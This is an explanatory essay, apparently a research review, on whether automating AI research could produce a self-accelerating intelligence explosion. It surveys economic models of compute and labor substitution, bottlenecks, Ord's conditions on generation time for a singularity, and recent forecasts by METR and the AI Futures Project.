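Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that each level of technology limits how many researchers can work usefully at the same time. Trammell thinks this limit may be decisive, but all of these models leave it out. In the Jones equation, enough researchers can make progress as fast as you like. Trammell points out that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to try one change before they know what to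 do next.

If this limit rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual condition holds. If it rises somewhat more slowly, growth can still become explosive but takes longer to do so. If it rises more slowly still, automation may make growth faster but steady. In a simple version, where each 1% gain in efficiency raises the limit by $p$%, progress accelerates only if $p \times r$ is greater than 1. With the computer vision estimate of $r = 1.44$, $p$ would have to be above about 0.7. Trammell notes that researchers have barely studied this quantity, and suggests measuring it by giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed time to work on a problem like NanoGPT.

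### What do the models assume about intelligence?

These models don't need a natural unit of intelligence, because capability comes between efficiency and research effort in the calculation and its units cancel. If Epoch AI had made its scale ten times as wide, tripling efficiency would add 71 points instead of 7.1, but each point would raise research effort by only a tenth as much, so effort would still rise 1.9-fold.

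They also don't require Chalmers's proportionality thesis. They replace it with $e$ and $c$, which researchers can estimate and which may be large or small. But the estimates describe only the range of capability that AI has already passed through.

The calculations also represent capability with a single number, so they treat two models with the same ECI score as equally useful for AI research, although one might be much better at choosing experiments. The calculations assume, too, that AI will add more of the same kind of effort that people have supplied so far. But an AI with better judgement than any person might find improvements that no number of ordinary researchers would, and past returns would then be a poor guide to future ones.

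Returns could also change abruptly because AI is better at improving some things than others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI cuts one of them to 0.5 units. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so efficiency almost doubles and then stops rising until somebody improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts, and their condition could hold during one.

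The feedback loop depends only on the capabilities that help with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these narrow capabilities from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and think the narrow ones are more likely to accelerate in the near term. Algorithmic efficiency could then grow faster and faster while AI improved much more slowly at work whose results are hard to check.

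## Could compute, data or human judgement hold it back?

A feedback loop that is accelerating today could still stall later. Better models supply more research labor, but AI research also needs chips for experiments, data to train on and good decisions about what to try, and a shortage of any of these could weaken the loop. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill reviewed the possible shortages in a note for METR and did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them.

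### Can extra researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other. Trains and buses are substitutes for many journeys. A bus and its driver are complements, because a second driver is no use without a second bus.

Economists usually describe this with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. Let $K$ be experimental compute and $L$ research labor, both equal to 1 today. If they have equal weight, the amount of research a laboratory gets done is

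$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}.$$

Compute and labor are substitutes if $\sigma$ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At $\sigma = 0.5$ the formula simplifies to $2KL/(K+L)$. On a fixed stock of chips, ten times as much labor then gives only 1.8 times as much research, and an unlimited number of AI researchers can at most double it. This table shows how many times as much research extra labor would bring on the same chips:

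| Elasticity of substitution | 2 times the labor | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

The first column hardly varies, so experience with small changes in staff is a poor guide to what a huge AI workforce could do. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), economists' estimates for other industries imply ceilings of 2 to about 100 times the present speed, but those estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold. Forethought considers a ceiling below 10 implausible for AI research and thinks the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1. It says the choice between those two values makes little difference until labor has grown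 more than a thousandfold. But the difference doesn't seem minor even at a thousandfold, where the formula gives 10 times as much research with an elasticity of 0.83 and 32 times as much with an elasticity of 1.

The condition for a self-sustaining acceleration also depends on the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 1, the return to research still has to exceed 1. If it is exactly 1, the return multiplied by labor's weight has to exceed 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts that weight at about a third, based on how AI companies divide their research spending. It estimates a return of about 0.96 from OpenAI's growth in staff and compute, which falls to 0.32 when multiplied by labor's weight. If the elasticity is below 1, extra AI researchers eventually stop helping, and the acceleration can't last unless new ideas get easier to find.

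### Opposite answers from the same data

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to measure the elasticity. Its 27 observations each give one company's staff, pay, chip prices and training compute for one year, and they cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

The method relies on how companies respond to prices. When researchers get more expensive relative to compute, a company that can easily replace researchers with compute will buy much more compute per researcher, while one that can't will change very little. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, meaning that a doubling of the relative price of labor went with a sixfold rise in compute per employee, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes.

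Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The answers differ because compute got cheaper while large experiments got more expensive. Suppose the price of a calculation falls to a tenth while the largest training run grows a hundredfold. An experiment 1% the size of the largest run then costs ten times as much as before. Companies were spending a growing share of their money on compute. If they were buying compute itself, they bought more because it got cheaper, as one would expect of a substitute. If they were buying large experiments, they spent more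 on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. But Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs. The wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true one had stayed constant, but if it changed, both results could be wrong. The second result is especially sensitive to this error because the assumption practically fixes the number of large experiments in advance.

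The first result also depends on how they calculate the price of compute. Another method lowers the result from above 1 to 0.89. They describe this as qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 means there would be a ceiling, although a high one (roughly 300 times the present speed with equal weights).

Epoch AI's figure shows that companies find experiments worth buying at today's prices, since they spend most of their research compute on them. It doesn't show what companies would do if research labor became almost free, so it doesn't settle the matter.

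### Would smaller or better experiments be enough?

Eth and Davidson argue that a laboratory can run more experiments on a fixed stock of chips. If training methods become twice as efficient, it can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. If the same gain also lets it run twice as many AI researchers, both inputs double and so does the amount of research, whatever the elasticity. The condition is then once again a return above 1.

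This only works if useful experiments don't have to grow with the best models. If they do, an experiment that uses 1% of the largest run's compute will still use 1% after the methods improve. Forethought replies that such experiments have been getting scarcer for a decade without slowing progress. Cunningham and colleagues collected figures showing that training compute has grown 4- to 5-fold a year, and the world's stock of AI computing power about 3.3-fold. If both rates held for five years, the number of full-size runs the world's chips could carry out would fall by about 80%.

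That is good evidence against an elasticity of zero. But companies were also hiring quickly, and progress might have been faster with more large experiments.

AI could also choose and design experiments better, and stop the hopeless ones early. *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* (Cunningham, 2025) explains that how much this would save depends on how the good ideas are distributed. Suppose one of 1,000 possible changes to a model works. If each is equally likely to be the one, even a brilliant researcher needs about 500 tests on average to find it. If the changes follow a pattern that lets the researcher rule out all but ten, the average falls to about five.

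In principle, AI could replace experiments altogether by working through every calculation in its reasoning. Forethought uses this toy example to show that labor can fully substitute for compute in the limit. It would be absurd in practice, because the AI doing the research also runs on chips, and a language model needs billions of operations to produce a single word of its reasoning. Predicting an experiment's result without working through the calculations would be much more useful.

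Another problem is that some methods show their advantage only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies may have found so many such methods because their compute kept growing, and that a lab with fixed compute would look for methods suited to small runs.

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they achieve. They also propose testing whether improvements found in small runs carry over to large ones. They admit that few organizations could run a test at frontier scale, because it would take as much compute as a frontier training run. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labor to make the experiment cheaper, or just asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Doubling one input is probably too small a change, since elasticities of 0.5 and 2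 imply 1.33 and 1.46 times as much research. A hundredfold increase in agents would be far more informative. If that increase barely helps while extra chips help a lot, compute is the binding limit.

### Weak links

People who use desktop computers today have 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) attributes this to "weak links", the tasks that machines haven't taken over. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert or which hypothesis to test.

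Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much these tasks limit the gains. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share $s$ of costs, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

where $\sigma$ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They use 0.3 for the American economy. Infinite productivity at a third of the economy would then raise output by only 18%.

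The same formula applies to AI research. With an elasticity of 0.3, the limit on the gain is a factor of 1.3 if half of the research is automated, 3.6 if 95% is and 7.2 if 99% is. With an elasticity of 0.5, the limits are 2, 20 and 100, the same as in Amdahl's law. There is always a limit unless AI does all of the research. These figures are likely to be too low if researchers whose tasks are automated can help with the remaining ones.

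This makes early data hard to interpret. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation, which is based on American business, growth looks the same for about 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or never manage the last 3%. After that, growth explodes if machines take over every task and slows down if they don't. AI research may have a much higher elasticity than the economy as a whole, and the simulation's historical data is shaky because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT to identify which tasks machines had taken over each year. But a laboratory could easily face the same uncertainty about its last few human tasks.

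When tasks are complements, spending shifts towards the ones that stay scarce. If agents kept getting cheaper while companies spent a rising share of their budgets on the few people who choose and check experiments, and projects spent more and more time waiting for those people, human work would be the bottleneck. OpenAI's rapid increase in the share of compute for coding agents is evidence against this so far, although that share would also rise while agents were still taking over new tasks.

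### Growth spurts

Training a model also has weak links, so a growth spurt can end. In the earlier example, the process that AI made 100 times as efficient now accounts for only 1% of the remaining compute, so doubling its efficiency again saves about half a percent of that compute.

A spurt can also end because a process has little room left to improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level chip code, which can improve at most twofold if it already runs at 50% efficiency. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as running finished models more efficiently, and less with designing new networks. Progress would speed up again if AI also learned to improve the other parts.

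A developer could detect this limit by recording how much compute each part of training uses. The limit is holding back progress if the parts that AI improves have shrunk to a small share of the total and the other parts are hardly getting more efficient.

### Quick gains that run out

AI agents may also run out of improvements they are able to find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can't reach the top of the tree. If agents can reach a share $\lambda$ of the possible improvements, the share still undiscovered is

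$$\lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)e^{-r_H x_H}$$

where $x_H$ and $x_A$ are spending on people and agents, and $r_H$ and $r_A$ are how quickly each finds improvements within reach. The table shows the share found if agents can reach 40% of the improvements and find them ten times as fast as people for the same money ($r_A = 0.5$ and $r_H = 0.05$ per $1,000):

| Budget | Agents alone | People alone |
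|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 25% | 10% |
| $10,000 | 40% | 39% |
| $20,000 | 40% | 63% |

With these numbers, the best plan is to spend about $3,600 on agents, then the rest on people. People then reduce what remains at the same percentage rate as before. The agents produce a jump in progress but don't permanently speed it up, unlike in the models where AI keeps adding to research effort.

Each new generation of agents can make harder improvements and produce another jump in progress. For agents to keep accelerating progress without people, each generation would have to improve the next by more than the previous generation did. If one generation raised the share of improvements that agents can make from 40% to 45%, the newly reachable improvements would have to raise it by more than another five points. Whether that happens depends on how many fairly easy improvements remain.

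Results from early 2026 are decent evidence for this pattern. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent work on his training code for two days. It tried about 700 changes, and the roughly 20 that helped cut training time by around 11% in total. Karpathy called the improvements real but not groundbreaking. By contrast, people working on the NanoGPT contest invented a training method called Muon, which cut the time by 21% and has since been adopted by developers of much larger models. Cunningham and Shetty guessed that agents could find improvements worth between a week and a month of professional work.

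AI's abilities can grow quickly, though. The paper quoted the mathematician Terence Tao's view that AI had been solving the easiest problems, but by the autumn OpenAI's models were producing what its chief scientist called groundbreaking mathematics. The paper's model also leaves out that human discoveries create new work for AI agents. A new training method like Muon, for example, comes with settings that agents can tune.

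One could test for this limit by giving the same agent two versions of a program, one that only people had improved and one that earlier agents had worked on until they got stuck. The limit is holding the agent back if it improves the first version a lot and the second very little. The agent's developer shouldn't have trained it on the problem, since METR (2026) warns that such training would make the agent look weaker than it is.

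### Faster research without wider ability

Even if agents kept finding improvements, only the narrow capabilities used in AI research might accelerate. Suppose algorithmic efficiency starts doubling twice a year instead of once, but each doubling raises wider ability by only 4% instead of 10%. Wider ability would then grow by about 8% a year, down from 10%.

Cunningham and colleagues find this plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimization problems, while other kinds of work may need data that developers don't have. They also describe how a narrow acceleration could become broad. An AI working only on raising benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from very few examples while in use, which would help with almost everything.

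To tell which is happening, researchers could compare progress on tasks that a program can score with progress on long, messy projects that experts judge. If progress sped up only on the program-scored tasks over several generations, the acceleration would be narrow.

### Could AI supply its own data?

If most progress comes from better data, as Millidge argues, the supply of data could limit recursive self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between filtering text for pretraining, which seems to give a one-time boost, and making data for later training, which developers can keep expanding. AI could help expand that data by designing more of the practice problems for reinforcement learning.

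Using AI to make training data should work best where a program can check the answer. AI can write a million programming problems with tests, but it can't so easily produce a million research projects with reliable judgements of whether they were worth doing. Making data also uses compute, so automating it could partly replace a shortage of data with a shortage of compute.

Ho and Whitfill want experiments that separate the contribution of data from that of algorithms. Researchers could train models with each combination of old and new algorithms and old and new data. If reaching some score took 100 units of compute with old algorithms and old data, 50 with only new algorithms and 20 with only new data, then data would have contributed more. This would show how heavily progress had depended on data, but not whether AI could supply that data. To test that, a developer could train successive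 models on data made entirely by AI and test them on new problems written by people. If progress stopped and a modest amount of data from people restarted it, the lack of such data would have been what was holding progress back.

### Could AI supply its own research taste?

Better research taste would ease the shortage of compute, because a laboratory that chose its experiments well would need fewer of them. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher. The sample is small and the effect is hard to guess, but if the figure is even roughly right, AI with excellent taste could greatly speed up research on the same chips.

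Current models are worse than experienced people at judging research proposals. They could learn from laboratories' records, which contain thousands of experiments with known results. A developer could hide the results and reward a model for predicting them correctly, so that part of research taste could be scored and trained. However, the records contain few full-scale training runs, and only experiments that somebody thought worth trying. A model trained on them might learn to predict the results of ordinary experiments without learning to recognize an unusual idea that deserves a large experiment.

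The most direct test of whether human judgement is still a limit would be to give two groups of agents the same compute and broad goal, and have experienced researchers choose the directions for one group. Anthropic's two experiments with human directions gave conflicting results. In both, agents could easily check their score, so the experiments couldn't show what happens when a choice takes months to prove right or wrong. If the guided group keeps finding better methods on problems with such slow feedback, human judgement is still a limit.

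## How fast and how far could it go?

In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a simple way for progress in computing to run away. Suppose computers take two years to double in speed, and AI then takes over the work of making them faster. The AI researchers run on the new computers, so they think twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year. The one after that takes half a year, then a quarter:

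$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4$$

By the end of year 4, computers would have doubled in speed infinitely many times. The arithmetic is correct, but the AI would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips in about two minutes for the twentieth doubling. Ord argues that the length of each round of improvement largely determines whether growth can become infinite, and that researchers have neglected this factor.

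### Explosive growth without a singularity

The table shows four ways a measure of AI ability, $A$, could grow. All four start at 2 and initially grow at 10% a year. They differ in how much a higher $A$ speeds up further improvement.

| Speed of improvement, $dA/dt$ | Kind of growth | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.2$ | Linear | 3.0 | 3.8 | 6 |
| $0.1\,A$ | Exponential | 3.3 | 4.9 | 15 |
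| $0.144\,A \ln A$ | Double exponential | 4.2 | 12.7 | 246,000 |
| $0.05\,A^2$ | Hyperbolic | 4.0 | 20 | Infinite from year 10 |

Double exponential and hyperbolic growth are both faster than any exponential, but only hyperbolic growth reaches infinity in a finite time. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, whom Cunningham quotes, call these "Type I" and "Type II" growth explosions, respectively. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every moment.

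The two kinds of growth can be hard to tell apart while they are happening. In year 5, the curve that never reaches infinity is slightly ahead of the one that gets there in year 10. Ord points out that measuring increasing returns over some range of ability wouldn't show which kind is under way, because returns could fall later.

Economic models of the feedback loop usually make the speed of improvement proportional to a power of $A$. With that formula, any power above 1 leads to a singularity, so a Type I explosion can't occur. Ord thinks the formula $A \ln A$ is also plausible. It would apply if $A$ were the number of AI researchers and each one became slightly more productive as colleagues were added, with productivity proportional to $\ln A$.

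Rising growth rates therefore do not prove that a singularity is coming. If an AI improved by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second and 30% in the third, and the pattern continued, it would be about 310 times as capable after a year, but its capability would never become infinite.

### Improvement comes in rounds

The equations in the table treat improvement as continuous, but real AI development is more like a series of steps. Somebody has to design, train and test a new model before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time".

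A singularity, in which ability becomes infinite by a definite date, can't happen if every round of improvement takes six months. Only twenty rounds fit into ten years, and each adds a finite amount, so ability would still be finite even if it were squared in every round. Reaching infinity by a definite date would take infinitely many rounds, so the rounds must keep getting shorter.

They also have to get shorter fast enough. Here are the total times, in years, for two loops whose rounds both shrink toward zero:

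| Rounds completed | Rounds of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... | Rounds of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.875 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 2.02 |
| 1,000 | Just under 1 | 6.5 |
| 1 million | Just under 1 | 13.4 |

The first loop finishes infinitely many rounds within a year, but the second never does because its total time grows without limit. Of its later rounds, 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than a half, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on.

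Ord's theorem combines this with a second condition. If $T_n$ is the length of the $n$th round and $\Delta A_n$ is the improvement it brings, ability has a singularity exactly when

$$\sum T_n \text{ is finite} \quad\text{and}\quad \sum \Delta A_n = \infty.$$

Even very large gains per round don't produce a singularity if the rounds shorten too slowly. In one of Ord's examples, the $n$th round takes time $1/n$ and multiplies $A$ by $2^A$, but there is no singularity. In another, the $n$th round takes time $1/n^{1.01}$ and adds only $1/n$ to $A$, and there is a singularity.

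This theorem is about infinity, but people could be in serious trouble long before that. If each round of the slower loop in the table made AI ten times as capable, ten rounds would make it ten billion times as capable in about two years.

The roboticist Hans Moravec had found the same threshold in a version of Solomonoff's model. Suppose the first generation of machines takes two years to design its successor, and the $n$th generation is $n^2$ times as fast as the first. The design times are 2 years, 6 months, 2.7 months and so on, which add up to about 3.3 years. If the $n$th generation is only $n$ times as fast, the total grows without limit. So the total time can be finite without exponential improvement from one generation to the next, but linear improvement isn't enough.

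Doubling time depends on how much each round of improvement achieves as well as how long the round takes, which is the generation time. Suppose three rounds each take a year and improve ability 2-fold, 4-fold and then 16-fold. The doubling time falls from 12 months to 6 and then 3, while the generation time stays at a year. A falling doubling time shows that growth is faster than exponential, but it isn't enough to show that a singularity is on the way.

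### How short could a round get?

AI can improve itself through several loops at once, and the time each cycle takes varies widely between them. Rewriting an agent's prompts and tools can take seconds, finding a better way to pretrain a model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines would take decades.

The shortest loops are probably the weakest. An agent that only rewrites its own prompts and tools might make thousands of changes a day, but it would soon run out of useful ones because the underlying model doesn't change. The larger gains come from slower loops that include a training run. Eth and Davidson considered AI that keeps making training faster, so that each generation arrives sooner than the last. Neither they nor Ord expects this to continue indefinitely.

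The AI Futures Project changed its forecasting model in August 2026 for a similar reason. It now simulates the leading company's training run, since most software improvements have no effect until somebody trains an AI with them. This made the simulated takeoff somewhat slower. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, also worries about delays that no simple model includes. He gives a 25% chance that going from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything will take at least six months, whatever the simulation shows.

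### Where would it stop?

If rounds can't get shorter than some minimum, growth settles down to whatever each round provides. A fixed gain per round then means linear growth, while a fixed percentage means exponential growth. Ord finds the exponential case quite plausible and expects an intelligence explosion to go through these phases:

1. People do all the research, and ability grows exponentially at human speed.
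2. AI takes over more of the work. The rounds get shorter, and growth is faster than exponential.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
4. Ability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Suppose the first round takes 26 weeks, each round makes AI 50% more capable and is 20% shorter than the last, and no round can take less than two weeks. Without the minimum, AI would reach a singularity in week 130. With the minimum, every round from week 121 takes two weeks. AI is then 130 times as capable as at the start, and by week 130 it is about 660 times as capable. If the ceiling is a million times the starting level, AI gets close to it around week 165, so the minimum delays the explosion by less than a year.

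In this example, the ceiling matters more than the exact shape of the curve. Ord lists several possible ceilings, the highest of which is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, and it could still lose an unfair game or fail to predict a chaotic system. Below that are limits on how much intelligence a given amount of energy and matter can support, then limits on what silicon chips or neural networks can do. Training data may also lack information about some kinds of work, especially work that relies on knowledge people can't easily put into words. A weakness in the AI that started the process might even cause it to stall early.

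Intelligence explosions could therefore end at very different levels, perhaps far below the best possible mind. Anyone who argues that AI would soon be nearly all-knowing has to assume that nothing would stop progress at a lower level.

There may be ways around some of these limits. *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, describes four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: scaling up present methods, finding a new paradigm, combining large numbers of agents, and recursive improvement. These can happen at the same time. For example, if neural networks reached their limit, a new kind of algorithm might allow further progress, while companies could run more copies of the AI they already had.

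The same report estimates how far present trends would go without any acceleration. Computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on chips 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold. Together, these multiply effective compute roughly tenfold each year, or ten billion-fold in a decade. Even if spending stopped growing, the report projects that the cost of running a given AI workload would fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1,000 in ten years.

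*From AGI to ASI* leaves open how much more capable that would make the best AI and at what point friction would slow the loop. Like Ord, it expects growth to follow an S-shaped curve rather than reach a true singularity.

### Forecasts made before the latest evidence

In a 2025 pilot study, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events) how likely AI progress was to speed up threefold by 2029. The experts put the chance at 20% and the superforecasters at 8%. METR has since found a roughly twofold speedup at Anthropic, with an overall range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz. That makes the superforecasters' 8% look low, but this is only one company, and the superforecasters may have had a different measure of progress in mind.

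Davidson and Tom Houlden, also in 2025, forecast how fast AI would progress after it could replace every researcher at a company. They gave about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would then produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would produce more than ten. A year of progress here means a year's combined gains from chips and software at recent rates. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, three years of progress is a thousandfold gain.

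Davidson and Houlden's forecast depends on three main quantities: how much the automated researchers speed up software progress at first, the return to research, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. The evidence on the return to research is limited. They acknowledge that the other two quantities are mostly guesswork.

Clark forecasts a better than 60% chance that an AI will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028. This is one well-informed person's reading of a trend that he told Axios will, if anything, get faster. A single such successor would be enough to make the forecast come true.

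METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) tries to forecast automation with fewer assumptions, using 8 parameters compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. Fewer parameters make a model easier to check, but they can't make up for missing data, and METR published this one in February, before most of the evidence of acceleration was available.

### How the AI Futures forecasts moved

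The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed forecasts, and they have changed a lot. One of its milestones is the automated coder, which is reached when a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

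By August the project had three ways to estimate the date, based on time horizons, company revenue and coding uplift (how much faster AI makes programmers). It trusts uplift most. Kokotajlo's estimates were that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that the automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold uplift. The extra speed, which is uplift minus 1, then has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes

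$$5 \times \log_2 19 \approx 21 \text{ months},$$

so the automated coder arrives in about May 2028. If the doubling time is 3.5 months, it arrives in about November 2027. If AI was making programmers only 20% faster in August, it arrives in about May 2029.

The evidence for the doubling time comes from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. But the earlier figure is the median for a group of heavy Claude Code users and the later one is a geometric mean from a different survey, so some of the rise could be due to those differences. Kokotajlo chose a slower rate than the surveys imply, partly because researchers he respects thought it was slower.

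All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be more encouraging if different people had chosen the inputs for each method. The forecasters admit they could have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views, and one of them saw the results of a simple version before choosing his inputs for the full one.

Then METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took its estimate that progress was nearly twice as fast as before and its guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. An acceleration of 1.9 times then means that AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of

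$$1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 \approx 1.7.$$

In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November. They had also judged that the world was moving more slowly than in their AI 2027 scenario, but they now calculated that it was five months ahead of the scenario.

They used several methods to forecast the superhuman AI researcher, an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI:

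| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the full model with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

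All of the forecasters now think this AI will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

The February date is the least convincing. It comes from discarding the great majority of the model's runs and keeping the few that happened to match METR's estimate. That is reasonable if the model is basically right and its inputs were a little off, but Lifland and colleagues couldn't determine why the model had been wrong. When they also required the runs to show a speedup of 1.2 times in May, the forecast became later.

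The other methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, since most of their data come from Anthropic. Extrapolating from Anthropic's automation levels is especially risky because the company has not yet rated any of its work as fully autonomous.

### How much is measurement and how much is judgement?

Eli Lifland moved his median date for the superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027, mostly because of one report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz thinks some people are overreacting and many of the rest should have changed their minds months ago. He puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

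Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that the benchmarks describe real work at all. He points to OpenAI's data on tasks inside the company, where the length of task that its AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario would predict. This is a good reason to doubt that when benchmark progress doubles in speed, everything else does too, though it doesn't directly refute the November methods, most of which don't use time horizons.

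METR's Ajeya Cotra raised a more alarming possibility, with a similar reservation. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) quotes her as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. She also said that the public debate badly needs more and better evidence.

The forecasts combine numbers of very uneven quality:

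| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Speed of benchmark progress at Anthropic | Measured, using models from one company |
| AI's share of the acceleration | METR's judgement |
| How much AI speeds up staff | Mostly surveys of the staff themselves |
| AI's research taste | Early tests on problems with checkable answers |
| Uplift needed to replace programmers | The forecasters' judgement |
| Return to research | Estimates from past growth, with strong assumptions |
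| Shortest possible generation time | Judgement |
| Distance to the ceiling | Judgement |

Most of the measured inputs describe how fast AI is improving now. The inputs that determine how long an acceleration would last, and how far it would go, are nearly all judgements. A forecast for 2027 can therefore be fairly well supported, but a forecast for the year after full automation is little more than an informed guess.

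Generation time would be one of the easier missing figures to obtain. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report it, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. The laboratories must already know when each training run started and when its successor began, so collecting the figures would take very little work. If generation time fell from six months to three and then held steady for several generations, that would be evidence of a lower limit. If it kept falling, the fastest phase might still be to come.
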